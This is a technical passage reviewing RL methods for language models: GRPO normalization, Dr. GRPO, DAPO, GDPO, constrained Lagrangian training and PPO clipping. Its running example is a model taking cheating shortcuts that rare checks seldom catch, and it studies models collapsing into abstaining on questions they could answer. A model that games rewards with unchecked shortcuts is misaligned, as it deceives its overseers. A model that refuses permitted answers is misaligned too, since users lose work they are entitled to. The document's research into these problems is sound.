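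The identity applies to the first update after the model writes its answers. It leaves out PPO-style clipping and any penalty for drifting from the original model.

A group that contains answers that obey the rule, unchecked shortcuts and a caught shortcut has three reward levels, so F doesn't cancel completely. In the group with four obedient answers and four shortcuts, one of them caught, raising F from 10 to 1,000 strengthens the push against the shortcut from 0.13 to 0.19. Raising F further has almost no effect.

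### Silent groups

If all the answers in a group earn the same reward, k is 0 or G and the update is zero. Bay and Yearick call this a silent group. When each answer has probability s of being correct, the chance of a silent group is

sᴳ + (1 − s)ᴳ

They applied this formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 math problems that lists how often the model Llama-3.1-8B solved each one in 64 attempts.

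| Group size G | Share of groups that are silent |
|---|---|
| 4 | 59% |
| 8 | 44% |
| 16 | 32% |
| 32 | 23% |
| 64 | 17% |

Drawing groups of eight from the recorded attempts gave 43%, so the formula is accurate here. About 11% of the problems give no learning signal at any group size, because the model solved them every time or never. These figures are for one fixed model. In a simulated training run, the share with no signal rose as the policies mastered more of the problems.

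Silent groups are more common with rare penalties than on Big-Math. If every answer takes the shortcut and p = 0.01, even groups of 64 are silent 53% of the time. Bay and Yearick also calculate how many answers a group needs for its average update to reach 95% of its strength in a very large group: 11 for a problem the model solves half the time, and 69 for one it solves 5% of the time. For an outcome with a 1% chance, their approximate formula gives about 250, though it tends to underestimate the number for such rare outcomes.

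### Dr. GRPO and DAPO

The simplest way to restore F's effect is to subtract the mean without dividing by the standard deviation. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls this version Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO Done Right". Dr. GRPO also removes the division by answer length, which had weakened the penalty for long wrong answers.

They objected to dividing by the standard deviation because it gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always or almost never solves, for which the standard deviation is small. Their objection did not concern severe penalties. By Bay and Yearick's calculation, GRPO gives a small improvement on a question with a 5% success rate about 2.3 times as much weight as the same improvement on a question with a 50% success rate. Dr. GRPO weights the two equally. With large groups, Dr. GRPO raises the average reward, while GRPO raises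 a transformed version, 2 arcsin √s, where s is the success rate.

The next table gives the factor that multiplies s₊ − s₋ for a group of eight answers in which the better ones earn 1 and the rest earn −F.

| Answers earning −F | GRPO, any F | Dr. GRPO, F = 9 | Dr. GRPO, F = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 1.09 | 109 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 1.88 | 188 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 2.50 | 250 |

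A model trained with Dr. GRPO still learns nothing from the many groups without a catch, but the rare group with one now has a large enough effect to make up for them.

*DAPO* (2025), a report from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, keeps the division by the standard deviation but removes groups that provide no training signal. Its dynamic sampling discards every prompt whose answers are all correct or all incorrect, and draws new prompts until the batch is full. The developers added several techniques to GRPO one at a time while training a 32-billion-parameter model. Dynamic sampling, the last one added, raised the model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 42 to 50.

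Discarding silent groups doesn't restore the effect of F, because the remaining groups still go through the division. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, prove that discarding them leaves the expected reward update per generated answer unchanged. The updates are larger, but each takes more answers to produce.

The filter could also remove penalties altogether. *DAPO* keeps a prompt only if some but not all of its answers are correct. A trainer might add a penalty for cheating without changing this filter. Then, if all eight answers are correct and a check catches one of them cheating, the filter discards the whole group, including the penalty.

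All three methods are in use. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, with GRPO. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) uses DAPO as its default, with both the division and dynamic sampling. Liu and colleagues trained their 7-billion-parameter Oat-Zero with Dr. GRPO. *Sample What You Say* (2026), which trains a model to produce answers with the probabilities it states, leaves out the division because the size of the advantage measures how far the model is from its target.

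### What dropping the division costs

Without the division, one learning rate again has to work for rewards of very different sizes. If F = 1,000 and one of eight shortcuts is caught, the update is 331 times as large as under GRPO.

Hard problems can also take longer to learn. Bay and Yearick simulated training on 6,000 problems with difficulties drawn from Big-Math. On the hardest quarter, GRPO reached a success rate of 0.99 and Dr. GRPO 0.88 in the same number of steps. DAPO was the fastest per step but had to generate 3.5 times as many answers. Unlike in a language model, learning one problem could not help or harm another, because the simulation gave each problem its own single adjustable number.

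*GDPO* (2026) reports a more serious failure in a real model. The model had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained to call software tools, with one reward for correctness and another for the right output format. The results are averages over five runs.

| Training | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% |

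Without the division, the model learned the task almost as well but never learned the format. This result may depend on how the two rewards combine, so it doesn't show that the division is necessary with a single reward.

The division can change what a model finally learns as well as how fast it learns. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) studies rewards that depend on the other answers in the group, such as a bonus for diversity. With these rewards, the division shifted the probabilities that training settles on by up to 0.19. The paper's calculations matched trained 9-billion-parameter models to within 0.01 at both group sizes tested.

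### When the exact size of a penalty matters

The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on how cautious the model should be, whereas a penalty for cheating usually only has to be large enough to deter it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that scoring only for accuracy teaches models to guess, because a guess might earn a point and "I don't know" never does. They propose giving 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer, where t is the confidence above which the model should answer.

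With t = 0.9, a wrong answer costs 9 points. A model that is 80% sure should abstain, because answering earns

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−9) = −1

on average. Suppose GRPO samples eight responses to such a question, and four of them answer while four abstain. The table gives the push toward answering, with and without the division.

| Wrong answers among the four | Chance | Push with division | Push without division |
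|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41.0% | +0.50 | +0.25 |
| 1 | 41.0% | −0.12 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 15.4% | −0.25 | −1.00 |
| 3 | 2.6% | −0.36 | −1.63 |
| 4 | 0.2% | −0.50 | −2.25 |
| Average | | +0.11 | −0.25 |

With the division, training encourages the model to answer a question on which it should abstain. In groups like this one, the average push favors answering whenever the model is more than about 72% sure, instead of 90%. An unlimited penalty would raise that threshold only to about 75%. A larger group raises it more. When eight of sixteen responses give an answer, the average push at 80% confidence is close to zero.

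The size of the penalty matters only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. A group with only wrong answers and abstentions, or only right and wrong answers, has two reward levels, so normalization cancels out the size of the penalty.

This gets worse as the model learns to abstain. Che and colleagues show that when a group contains at most one answer, that answer's advantage is +√(G − 1) if it is right and −√(G − 1) if it is wrong. The penalty then acts as if it were 1, and the threshold for answering falls to 50%. For the question above, the expected advantage of a lone answer among eight responses is

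0.8 × 2.65 − 0.2 × 2.65 = +1.59

for any penalty. They confirmed this by training a small answer-or-abstain component on top of a frozen language model, with penalties of 1, 4 and 9 and groups of 64 and 256. Once answers were rarer than about one per group, the size of the penalty made no difference in any combination.

For a question between the two thresholds, GRPO can therefore push the model to abstain when answers are common and to answer when they are rare. Training settles at an intermediate rate of answering that depends on the group size.

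### Training with different penalties

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, tested the widest range of penalties, and they used Dr. GRPO, so the size of the penalty could affect training. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles with penalties of 0, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20. With no penalty, about 15% of the model's answers were wrong and it almost never abstained. Penalties of 1 to 5 cut wrong answers below 2%, and the model abstained on 5–10% of the easy puzzles and 60–95% of the hard ones. A penalty of 10 cut wrong answers below 1%, and at 20 the model abstained on every puzzle.

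The run with a penalty of 10 came close to the same failure. The model abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles around step 80, but on 10% by step 300. A severe penalty can therefore make a model far too cautious before it learns when caution is useful.

For a 4-billion-parameter model on harder mathematics problems, raising the penalty in training from 0 to 10 reduced wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75% and raised abstentions from almost none to 34%. Mohamadi and colleagues also tested 11 leading models of the time without any further training, telling them in the prompt that they would lose up to 100 points for a wrong answer. Even so, the models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong.

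Other experiments fix the penalty for a wrong answer at 1 and vary the reward for abstaining, b, which amounts to varying the penalty. Subtracting b from every reward and dividing by 1 − b keeps the reward for a correct answer at 1, sets the reward for abstaining to 0, and makes the penalty (1 + b)/(1 − b). GRPO's normalization removes this shift and rescaling, so the two versions produce the same advantages.

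*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model this way on factual questions, using GRPO with the division. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) used GRPO to train two smaller models on medical multiple-choice questions. The table converts both papers' settings to equivalent penalties.

| Experiment | Equivalent penalty | Abstained | Wrong |
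|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues, Llama 8B | 0.33 | 15.4% | 26.9% |
| | 1 | 24.0% | 19.4% |
| | 3 | 33.7% | 15.8% |
| Jha and colleagues, Granite 2B | 0.33 | 0% | 50.8% |
| | 0.6 | 7% | 46.4% |
| | 1 | 78% | 6% |
| | 1.86 | 100% | 0% |
| Jha and colleagues, Qwen 4B | 0.33 | 0% | 39.3% |
| | 0.6 | 6.5% | 33.3% |
| | 1 | 16% | 27% |
| | 1.86 | 41% | 10.3% |

A larger penalty led to more abstaining in all three models, so the division doesn't erase the penalty's effect when groups often contain all three outcomes. But the penalties in all the experiments were small, not near the range where the cap would matter most, and Jha and colleagues tested on only about 100 questions.

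The Granite model's jump from 7% to 78% fits a condition that Che and colleagues derive. A model can collapse into always abstaining only if answering every question would lose points on average. Before training, Granite got 46.8% of the questions right when it had to answer. Answering everything would gain an average of 0.15 points per question with a penalty of 0.6 and lose 0.06 with a penalty of 1. Qwen got 67.5% right. It would still gain slightly with a penalty of 1.86, and it never stopped answering.

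The condition is necessary but not sufficient. With the penalty equivalent to 3, the Llama model would have lost about 0.8 points per question by answering as it did before training, yet it still answered two-thirds of the time. The division may be part of the reason, since it weakens the penalty as answers become rare.

*KARL* (2026) describes an "abstention trap," in which a model trained with GRPO can get stuck abstaining. The rewards are 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. Early in training, many groups contain only wrong answers and abstentions, and in all of these GRPO reinforces abstaining. Once the model always abstains, all the rewards in each group are equal, so the model stops learning.

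Removing the division doesn't prevent this. Che and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model without it, on a mixture of questions the model usually got right and questions it usually got wrong. They looked at 500 held-out questions that the model could answer correctly about 95% of the time. In all three runs, the median probability that it would try to answer one of these fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps and never recovered.

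The penalties on the hard questions had made the model stop answering the easy ones. When the trainers removed the reward signal from the hard questions and changed nothing else, the model kept answering. A 7-billion-parameter model also stopped answering within ten steps, but it started again after more than 6,000 steps. The collapse lasts because a model that almost never answers gets almost no reward signal about answering. Many trainers add a KL penalty to keep a model close to its original behavior, but its effect on answering weakens at the same rate as the reward signal.

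Che and colleagues conclude that trainers should take the decision to abstain out of training. Instead, the model would answer every question and report its confidence, and training would reward both correct answers and accurate confidence. The threshold applies only when people use the model, so a trainer can require 90% or 99% confidence without putting a large number into the reward. The smaller model's confidence passed the threshold on about 80% of questions, up from 47%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%.

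Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues also got better results from a separate decision in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026). They trained a 14-billion-parameter model with thresholds t of 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90, and gave a reward of 1 − t for a correct answer and −t for a wrong one. These are Kalai and colleagues' rewards multiplied by 1 − t, so the penalty never exceeds 1 but is still nine times the gain when t = 0.9. From each answer's reward, they subtracted the average reward of the other answers in the group, and they did not divide by the standard deviation.

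None of their changes to the training produced a consistent gain, although each run used only 504 questions. They also trained a second component to judge whether the original model's answers were correct and to withhold the doubtful ones. Compared with a filter based on the original model's own confidence, this component raised the share of trivia questions answered from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut the error rate among those answers from 23.0% to 14.5%. On a second set of questions, it scored worse than a model that always abstains.

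## Weighting a penalty against other rewards

Trainers often reward a language model for several things at once. The model might earn points for a correct answer, the right format and a short response, and lose points if a check catches it breaking a rule. The usual method multiplies each term by a weight and adds the results. With one task reward R and one penalty, the sum is

r = R − wC

where C is 1 for a caught violation and 0 otherwise. The penalty size F has become a weight, w. In the shortcut example, R is 1 for an unchecked shortcut and 0 for anything else, and w is 1,000.

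If GRPO normalizes this sum, its cap applies to w as it did to F. But a trainer can instead normalize the terms separately before adding them, or leave the penalty out of the normalization.

### Normalizing each reward separately

*GDPO* illustrates the problem using two answers and two rewards, each of which is 0 or 1. Suppose one answer earns nothing. If the other earns one reward, the totals are 0 and 1, and if it earns both, they are 0 and 2. GRPO gives the answers advantages of −0.71 and +0.71 in both cases, so earning two rewards counts for no more than earning one. (These figures use the sample standard deviation. With the population version, they would be −1 and +1.)

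The proposed method, GDPO, normalizes each reward within the group, multiplies each result by its weight and adds the products. The better answer then gets +0.71 for one reward and +1.41 for two. A final step normalizes these sums over the whole batch so that advantages don't grow with the number of rewards. Without that step, some training runs failed to converge.

Normalizing each reward separately doesn't recover every lost signal. Suppose two answers in a group of three earn only the first reward, and the third answer earns only the second reward. All the totals are 1, so GRPO learns nothing from the group. *GDPO* presents this as a case its method handles, but the advantages for the two rewards are exact opposites, so they cancel if the weights are equal.

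In tests on tool use, mathematics and programming, GDPO mostly did better than GRPO. The tool-calling model from the previous section averaged 32.8% accuracy with GDPO and used the correct format 80.7% of the time, gains of 2.6 and 4.3 percentage points over GRPO. On AIME problems, another 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 29.4% with GDPO and 23.1% with GRPO, and it exceeded the length limit less often with GDPO. On programming problems with three rewards, pass rates were about equal, but models trained with GDPO wrote programs with fewer bugs.

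For the shortcut example, take groups of eight answers again, four of which take the shortcut. Setting the raw penalty to 1,000 instead of 1 makes no difference, because normalizing C removes its scale. The weight does matter, because GDPO applies it after that normalization. Before the final batch step, the average push on the log-odds of the shortcut is about

0.50 − 0.0075w

so a weight above 66 turns training against the shortcut at p = 0.01. No weight could do that when GRPO normalized the sum.

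The final step, like PPO, requires that the batch usually contain a catch. With 64 of these groups in a batch, about 8% of batches have no catch, and the average push stays close to zero however large the weight is. With 512 groups, nearly every batch has several catches, and a weight of about 70 is enough. Much larger weights add little, because the penalty then accounts for almost all of the batch's standard deviation and behaves like the only reward. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) shows that with a single reward, the weight cancels out of the final advantages.

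*CorrGRPO* (2026) modifies the final step by multiplying every advantage in a batch by the same factor. This changes the size of the update but not the balance between rewards within the batch. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) argues more broadly that separate normalization still weights rewards implicitly, so conflicting rewards can still interfere when they update the same policy.

### When weights fail to set priorities

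*GDPO* also tested whether changing the reward weights changes what a model prioritizes. A 7-billion-parameter model earned one reward for solving a mathematics problem and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. The length limit was easier to learn. In a smaller model trained on the same two rewards, the length reward came close to its maximum within about 100 steps, while accuracy fell at first.

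Cutting the weight on the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often answers exceeded the limit. Only a weight of 0.25 made a clear difference. Giving short answers the length reward only if they were also correct worked more reliably. The table gives the results on AIME.

| Training | Length reward | Accuracy | Answers over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 55.4% | 85.6% |
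| GRPO | Any short answer | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO | Any short answer | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO | Correct short answers only | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO | Correct short answers only | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Once the length reward was conditional, changing its weight also had a steadier effect.

A trainer could, in the same way, give the task reward only when the model follows the rules. But as with any reward of 0 or 1, the model would lose only one point for a caught shortcut. This therefore works only if checks cover nearly every answer.

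A weight can also be too large. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) warns that a strong length penalty can give a model's best answers negative advantages, which discourages the model from producing them. To prevent this, the paper proposes choosing the weight so that an answer with the group's highest reward and average length has an advantage of at least zero.

### Constrained training

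Finding good weights by hand becomes much harder as the number of rules grows. In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) trained a simulated agent to reach a goal while following three rules: keep a marker in view 90% of the time, avoid lava 99% of the time, and avoid a flat battery 99% of the time. They tried seven weights for each rule. When they applied only two of the rules, 2 of the 49 combinations of weights produced an agent that obeyed both and did the task well, but when they applied all three, none of the 343 combinations did.

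Constrained training lets the trainer choose an acceptable rate of violations instead of a weight. The aim is to maximize the average reward, J_R, while keeping the average cost, J_C, at or below a limit d. The algorithm combines the two in

J_R − λ(J_C − d)

where λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is the penalty's weight. The policy learns to maximize this expression. Meanwhile, a separate rule adjusts the multiplier:

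λ ← max(0, λ + K(J_C − d))

Here K is a step size. The multiplier rises while violations exceed the limit and falls when they drop below it. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018) updates the multiplier more slowly than it updates the policy, so the policy has time to adjust as the multiplier changes.

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, point out that this rule tends to overshoot, so violations swing above and below the limit. They made the multiplier also respond to how far violations currently exceed the limit and how fast they are rising, which reduced the swings in simulated robot tasks.

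*Safe RLHF* (2023) uses a multiplier to train a 7-billion-parameter language model, with one model scoring helpfulness and another scoring harm. Over three rounds of training, which also added new data, harmful responses to test prompts fell from 53.1% to 2.5%. The paper also tested fixed weights from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 5 or more made the model safer but less helpful, and weights of 0.5 or less did the reverse. Even weights of 1 and 2 gave smaller improvements than the multiplier.

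When checks are rare, the trainer has to account for undetected violations. If every answer takes the shortcut and p = 0.01, the measured violation rate is 1%. A limit of 1% is therefore already met, and the multiplier never rises. To hold the true rate to 1%, the trainer must set the limit at 0.01%, which requires knowing p. Starting from zero with K = 1, the multiplier then rises by an average of 0.0099 per update while every answer takes the shortcut. It takes 10,000 updates to reach 99, the level at which the shortcut no longer has an advantage. The trainer does not have to calculate the necessary penalty, but the multiplier still has to reach it.

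In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) return to a fixed weight, which applies only while the average cost exceeds the limit. They prove that if rewards lie between 0 and R_max, a weight of R_max/ε limits the excess to ε. With a maximum reward of 1 and an allowed excess of 0.01%, this weight is 10,000. That is larger than needed, since any weight above 99 deters the shortcut, and they used a moderate weight in practice.

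### Caps on the multiplier

A multiplier can become very large if the policy takes a long time to meet the limit. *Value constrained model-free continuous control* (2019) notes that this makes the values large too and can destabilize learning. Trainers cap multipliers for much the same reason they clip rewards.

Stooke and colleagues divide the whole objective by one plus the multiplier:

(J_R − λJ_C) / (1 + λ)

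*PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) uses the same division for language models. The table shows its effect on the shortcut example.

| Multiplier λ | Weight on the gain | Weight on a catch | Average for a shortcut | Average without the division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | +0.99 | +0.99 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | +0.09 | +0.90 |
| 99 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0 | 0 |
| 999 | 0.001 | 0.999 | −0.009 | −9.0 |
| 999,999 | 0.000001 | 0.999999 | −0.01 | −9,999 |

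The division never changes which choice is better, because it shrinks the gain and the penalty equally. But getting caught can't subtract more than 1, so the average reward for a shortcut never falls below −0.01. Once the multiplier is high, raising it further mainly shrinks the gain.

Roy and colleagues force the multipliers and the weight on the main reward to sum to one. With a single penalty, this is equivalent to dividing the combined objective by 1 + λ, where λ is the original multiplier, so weights of 0.01 on the main reward and 0.99 on the penalty correspond to λ = 99. With several penalties, the main reward can lose almost all its weight while the policy is still breaking some of the rules. To prevent this, they add success at the main task as another constraint, with its own multiplier.

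The third option is a simple upper limit on the multiplier. *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calculates how high the limit must be so that reducing violations takes priority over any gain in reward. The required limit is inversely proportional to the smallest probability of reaching a costly situation, so a trainer who checks a tenth as often needs a limit ten times as high. In the shortcut example, the required limit is about 100. With a limit of 50, a shortcut would still earn +0.49 on average, and the multiplier would stay at 50 while the violations continued.

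Stooke and colleagues also rescale the gradient of the cost to the same length as the gradient of the reward. The same settings then work even when rewards are ten times larger or smaller. Like the other normalizations, this cancels the size of the penalty, so at a given multiplier, a penalty of 1,000 per violation produces the same update as a penalty of 1.

### How normalization changes the multipliers

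Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, combine GRPO with multipliers that sum to one. They prove that if GRPO normalizes the weighted sum, each term's effective multiplier becomes

λ × (standard deviation of the term) / (standard deviation of the sum)

The effective weights therefore change from group to group. Suppose the multiplier has reached 0.99 for the penalty, leaving 0.01 for the gain. In a group with no catch, only the gain varies, so the sum's standard deviation is 0.01 times the gain's. Normalization divides by that standard deviation, which gives the gain an effective weight of 0.01/0.01, or 1, and cancels the multiplier's reduction.

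This happens in 96% of groups when four of the eight answers take the shortcut and p = 0.01. Girgis and colleagues' Constrained GRPO avoids the problem by normalizing each term separately before applying the multipliers. The table compares the push toward the shortcut.

| What GRPO normalizes | Groups with no catch | Groups with one catch | Average over all groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weighted sum | +0.50 | −0.18 | +0.47 |
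| Each term separately | +0.005 | −0.18 | −0.0025 |

With separate normalization, the rare catches narrowly outweigh the frequent gains. Their average effect is small compared with the noise from individual groups, so training would need many groups for that effect to show. Unlike GDPO, Constrained GRPO has no final batch step that could enlarge the gain again when a batch contains no catch.

Normalizing the sum can also make a penalty too strong. In a grid world with lava, Girgis and colleagues found that a weight of 0.01 on the lava penalty was enough to reduce lava visits almost to their minimum. Agents were rewarded only for reaching the goal, so if no attempt in a group reached it, only the penalties varied, and they determined the update. Agents trained with separate normalization responded more gradually to the weight and reached the goal more often.

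They also trained a 3-billion-parameter model to plan routes for a car. The benchmark, NAVSIM-v2, scores each drive from 0 to 1. Causing a collision, leaving the drivable area, driving the wrong way or ignoring a traffic light reduces the score to 0. Otherwise, the score depends on factors such as progress and comfort. The benchmark's first stage uses real scenes, and the second uses synthetic scenes in which the car often starts out of position and has to correct its course. The constrained methods set a target of 99% compliance for each of the first three rules.

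| Training | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.651 | 0.444 |
| GRPO, any violation zeroes the reward | 0.612 | 0.381 |
| GRPO, tuned fixed weights, sum normalized | 0.463 | 0.350 |
| GRPO, tuned fixed weights, terms normalized separately | 0.623 | 0.385 |
| Constrained GRPO, sum normalized | 0.743 | 0.436 |
| Constrained GRPO, terms normalized separately | 0.774 | 0.516 |
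| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.737 | 0.536 |

Zeroing the reward for any violation made the model worse than it was before training. A plan that breaks one rule then earns the same as one that breaks several, so the model gets no credit for partial improvement.

When GRPO normalized the sum, the multiplier for leaving the drivable area rose almost to its maximum of 1, but compliance stayed below the target throughout training. The model kept making faster progress along the route even though the reward for progress had almost no nominal weight. With separate normalization, compliance improved within about 1,000 steps, and progress fell as its weight fell. On the first-stage test, which used new scenes, 92.8% of plans stayed in the drivable area with separate normalization and 88.7% when GRPO normalized the sum, both short of 99%.

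The first stage has only 450 scenes, so the gap between 0.774 and 0.743 is fairly weak evidence. The gap on the second stage is larger and comes from 5,462 scenes. PPO-Lagrangian, which combines PPO with multipliers, did best there, but it needs a separate critic, and its car made less progress than the one trained with Constrained GRPO.

On grade-school mathematics problems, Constrained GRPO was more accurate than GDPO at all three model sizes. The largest gap was at 7 billion parameters, where Constrained GRPO scored 88.7% and GDPO scored 76.8%. GDPO's answers were less than half as long in that test. Part of the accuracy gap therefore comes from the objective, because Constrained GRPO raised the weight on correctness whenever accuracy fell below a target.

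### Adding the penalty after normalization

The penalty can also skip normalization entirely. GRPO normalizes the task reward as usual, and the trainer subtracts a fixed amount from the advantage of any answer that a check catches:

A = (R − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R) − K × C

Here K is the penalty's weight, measured in standard deviations of the task reward. *ExTra* (2026) weights a bonus for novel solutions the same way. Because the bonus doesn't enter the mean or the standard deviation, its weight has the same meaning in every group, and the bonus doesn't shrink the signal from the task reward.

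In groups of eight with four shortcuts, the average push is about 0.50 − 0.0025K. The penalty outweighs the reward once K exceeds roughly 200, and the push against the shortcut then grows linearly with K. Batches don't need to contain a catch for this to work. The penalty works even when all eight answers take the shortcut, because the other seven get no reward that offsets it. Of all these ways to combine a penalty with GRPO's normalization, this one comes closest to letting a harsher penalty substitute for checking. It also brings back the large, irregular updates that normalization was meant to prevent.

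*Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control* (Rownak, Bhatti and Ahmed, 2026) uses a penalty of this kind in a method called A-GRPO. The paper applies the method to a simulated hybrid vehicle that had to finish a 3,605-step trip with its battery within 0.2 percentage points of 55% charge. A-GRPO includes one penalty in the reward before normalization and subtracts others afterward. The main penalty subtracted afterward is K times the violation, which is how far the final charge lies outside the permitted band, divided by the 0.2-point tolerance and clipped.

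They prove that trips that violate the limit always get lower advantages than trips that meet it if

K > 2 × (largest normalized advantage) / (smallest violation)

The normalized advantages of two trips can differ by at most twice the largest one, so a penalty larger than that outweighs any advantage a violating trip has from its other rewards.

A-GRPO raises K by 1% after each update in which fewer than 99% of trips meet the limit, but never above 0.10. This cap is far too low for the guarantee to hold in general. Normalized advantages usually have a standard deviation of 1, so the largest is at least 1. With K at 0.10, the guarantee would then hold only if every violation exceeded 20 times the tolerance. Rownak and colleagues call the condition conservative and credit the separation partly to the penalty in the reward.

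Over the last fifth of training, A-GRPO met the limit on an average of 75.4% of trips across four runs, compared with 27.4% across three runs for PPO-Lagrangian. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adding a penalty after normalization, because A-GRPO also has no critic, which is a considerable advantage when a violation can be detected only after 3,605 steps.

A-GRPO subtracts a second penalty after normalization, based on the distance from the exact target. In tests that varied one setting at a time, raising this penalty's weight from 0.01 to 0.10 increased the share of successful trips from 51.1% to 75.0%, but at 0.15 the share fell to 57.3%. Success also rose and then fell as the multiplier on the penalty in the reward increased, with 39.8% at 100, 79.7% at 350 and 49.2% at 1,000. The researchers attribute the drop at 1,000 to noisier gradients. Each setting was run only once.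 Every trip was checked, so these results don't show how the method would handle rare checks.

In all four main runs, K reached its cap by about update 200 and stayed there, because training never reached the 99% target. Rownak and colleagues also tried caps of 0.5, 1 and 2, and performance got worse with each increase.

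## Limits on the update itself: ratio clipping, gradient clipping and Adam

A penalty added after normalization reaches the policy update at full size, but three mechanisms can limit the update itself. PPO stops learning from a sample once the action's probability has moved far enough, training code often caps the gradient's length, and Adam, the usual optimizer, cancels most of the effect of the gradient's size.

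### Ratio clipping for a penalized action

PPO collects a batch of samples and then takes several gradient steps on it. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, track how far the policy has moved with the ratio

ρ = (probability of the action now) / (probability when the batch was collected)

and maximize, for each sample,

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

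For a negative advantage, this equals ρA as long as ρ is above 1 − ε. Below that, it is constant, so its gradient is zero. With ε = 0.2, if a shortcut starts with a probability of 50%, catching it contributes no gradient once its probability is below 40%, whether F is 1,000 or 1,000,000.

The next batch starts from the new policy, so the probability can fall by another fifth. Going from 50% to 0.01% takes 39 batches that each contain the penalty, because 0.5 × 0.8³⁹ is just under 0.0001. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range for ε. The same drop takes 81 batches at 0.1 and 24 at 0.3.

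A trainer therefore has to penalize shortcuts repeatedly rather than more severely, which is slow when checks are rare. With 64 answers per batch and p = 0.01, reducing the shortcut rate to 0.01% would take about 75,000 batches, because catches become rarer as the rate falls. This estimate assumes that nothing raises the probability of a shortcut between catches, but unchecked shortcuts raise it by up to a fifth per batch. If every batch moved the policy as far as the clip allows, the shortcut rate would fall only if more than 45% of batches contained a catch. At a shortcut rate of 50%, only about 28% of batches contain one.

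Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *UP*, define a token's probability capacity as the distance its probability can still move before the gradient vanishes. For a penalized token it is

current probability − (1 − ε) × old probability

At the start of a batch, a token at 50% can fall by 10 percentage points and a token at 1% by only 0.2.

In language models, the limit usually applies to each token separately. If the probability of every token in a 39-token answer falls by a fifth in one batch, that exact answer becomes about 6,000 times less likely. But if the choice to take the shortcut depends on a single token, the probability of that choice falls by only a fifth. Group sequence policy optimization (GSPO), a relative of GRPO, instead clips the average change per token over the whole answer. Fan and colleagues used GSPO with a lower limit of 0.0003, which lets the probability of a 1,000-token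 answer fall by about 26%.

### Steps that jump past the limit

Ratio clipping cannot stop a single large step, because it acts only after a step has taken ρ past the limit. Every batch starts with ρ = 1, where the clipped and unclipped objectives have the same gradient, as Schulman and colleagues point out. The table shows the effect of one caught answer under plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01, starting from a shortcut rate of 50%.

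| Advantage of the catch | Gradient steps until the clip acts | Shortcut rate at that point |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 83 | 40% |
| −10 | 9 | 39% |
| −100 | 1 | 38% |
| −1,000 | 1 | 0.7% |

The severity of a penalty still matters. For advantages between zero and about −80, a harsher penalty reaches the limit in fewer steps, and for more negative advantages it overshoots the limit by more. Huang, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) reach a matching conclusion from theory in *PPO-Clip Attains Global Optimality*. In their analysis, the clipping range affects how many updates count but not their size, which scales with the size of the advantage. Advantage normalization removes most of the overshoot because it keeps every advantage in a batch of 64 within 7.9 of zero.

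If the trainer takes one gradient step per batch, ρ is 1 for every sample and the clip does nothing. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) notes that a trainer can therefore have clipping switched on without it taking effect. Many language-model trainers fall between the two cases. For example, Fan and colleagues split batches of 512 prompts into minibatches of 32, which gives 16 updates per pass. If each answer appears in only one of those minibatches, the clip either blocks the penalty on a token entirely, because earlier updates have already pushed the token's probability below the limit, or lets it through in full.

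Even with many small steps, clipping limits the ratios only loosely. When it zeroes a sample's gradient, updates from other samples can still change that action's probability because all the samples share the same weights. In *You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO*, Sun, Kurin and colleagues (2022) trained a simulated four-legged robot with ε = 0.1, which should keep ratios between 0.9 and 1.1. The observed ratios ranged from about 0.007 to 4.48, and reusing each batch more often widened the range. Their method drops the clip and stops reusing a batch once its ratios differ from 1 by more than a set amount on average. It did better than PPO on many robot-control tasks, but it restricts the effect of a rare penalty less, because one action can become far less likely without changing the average much.

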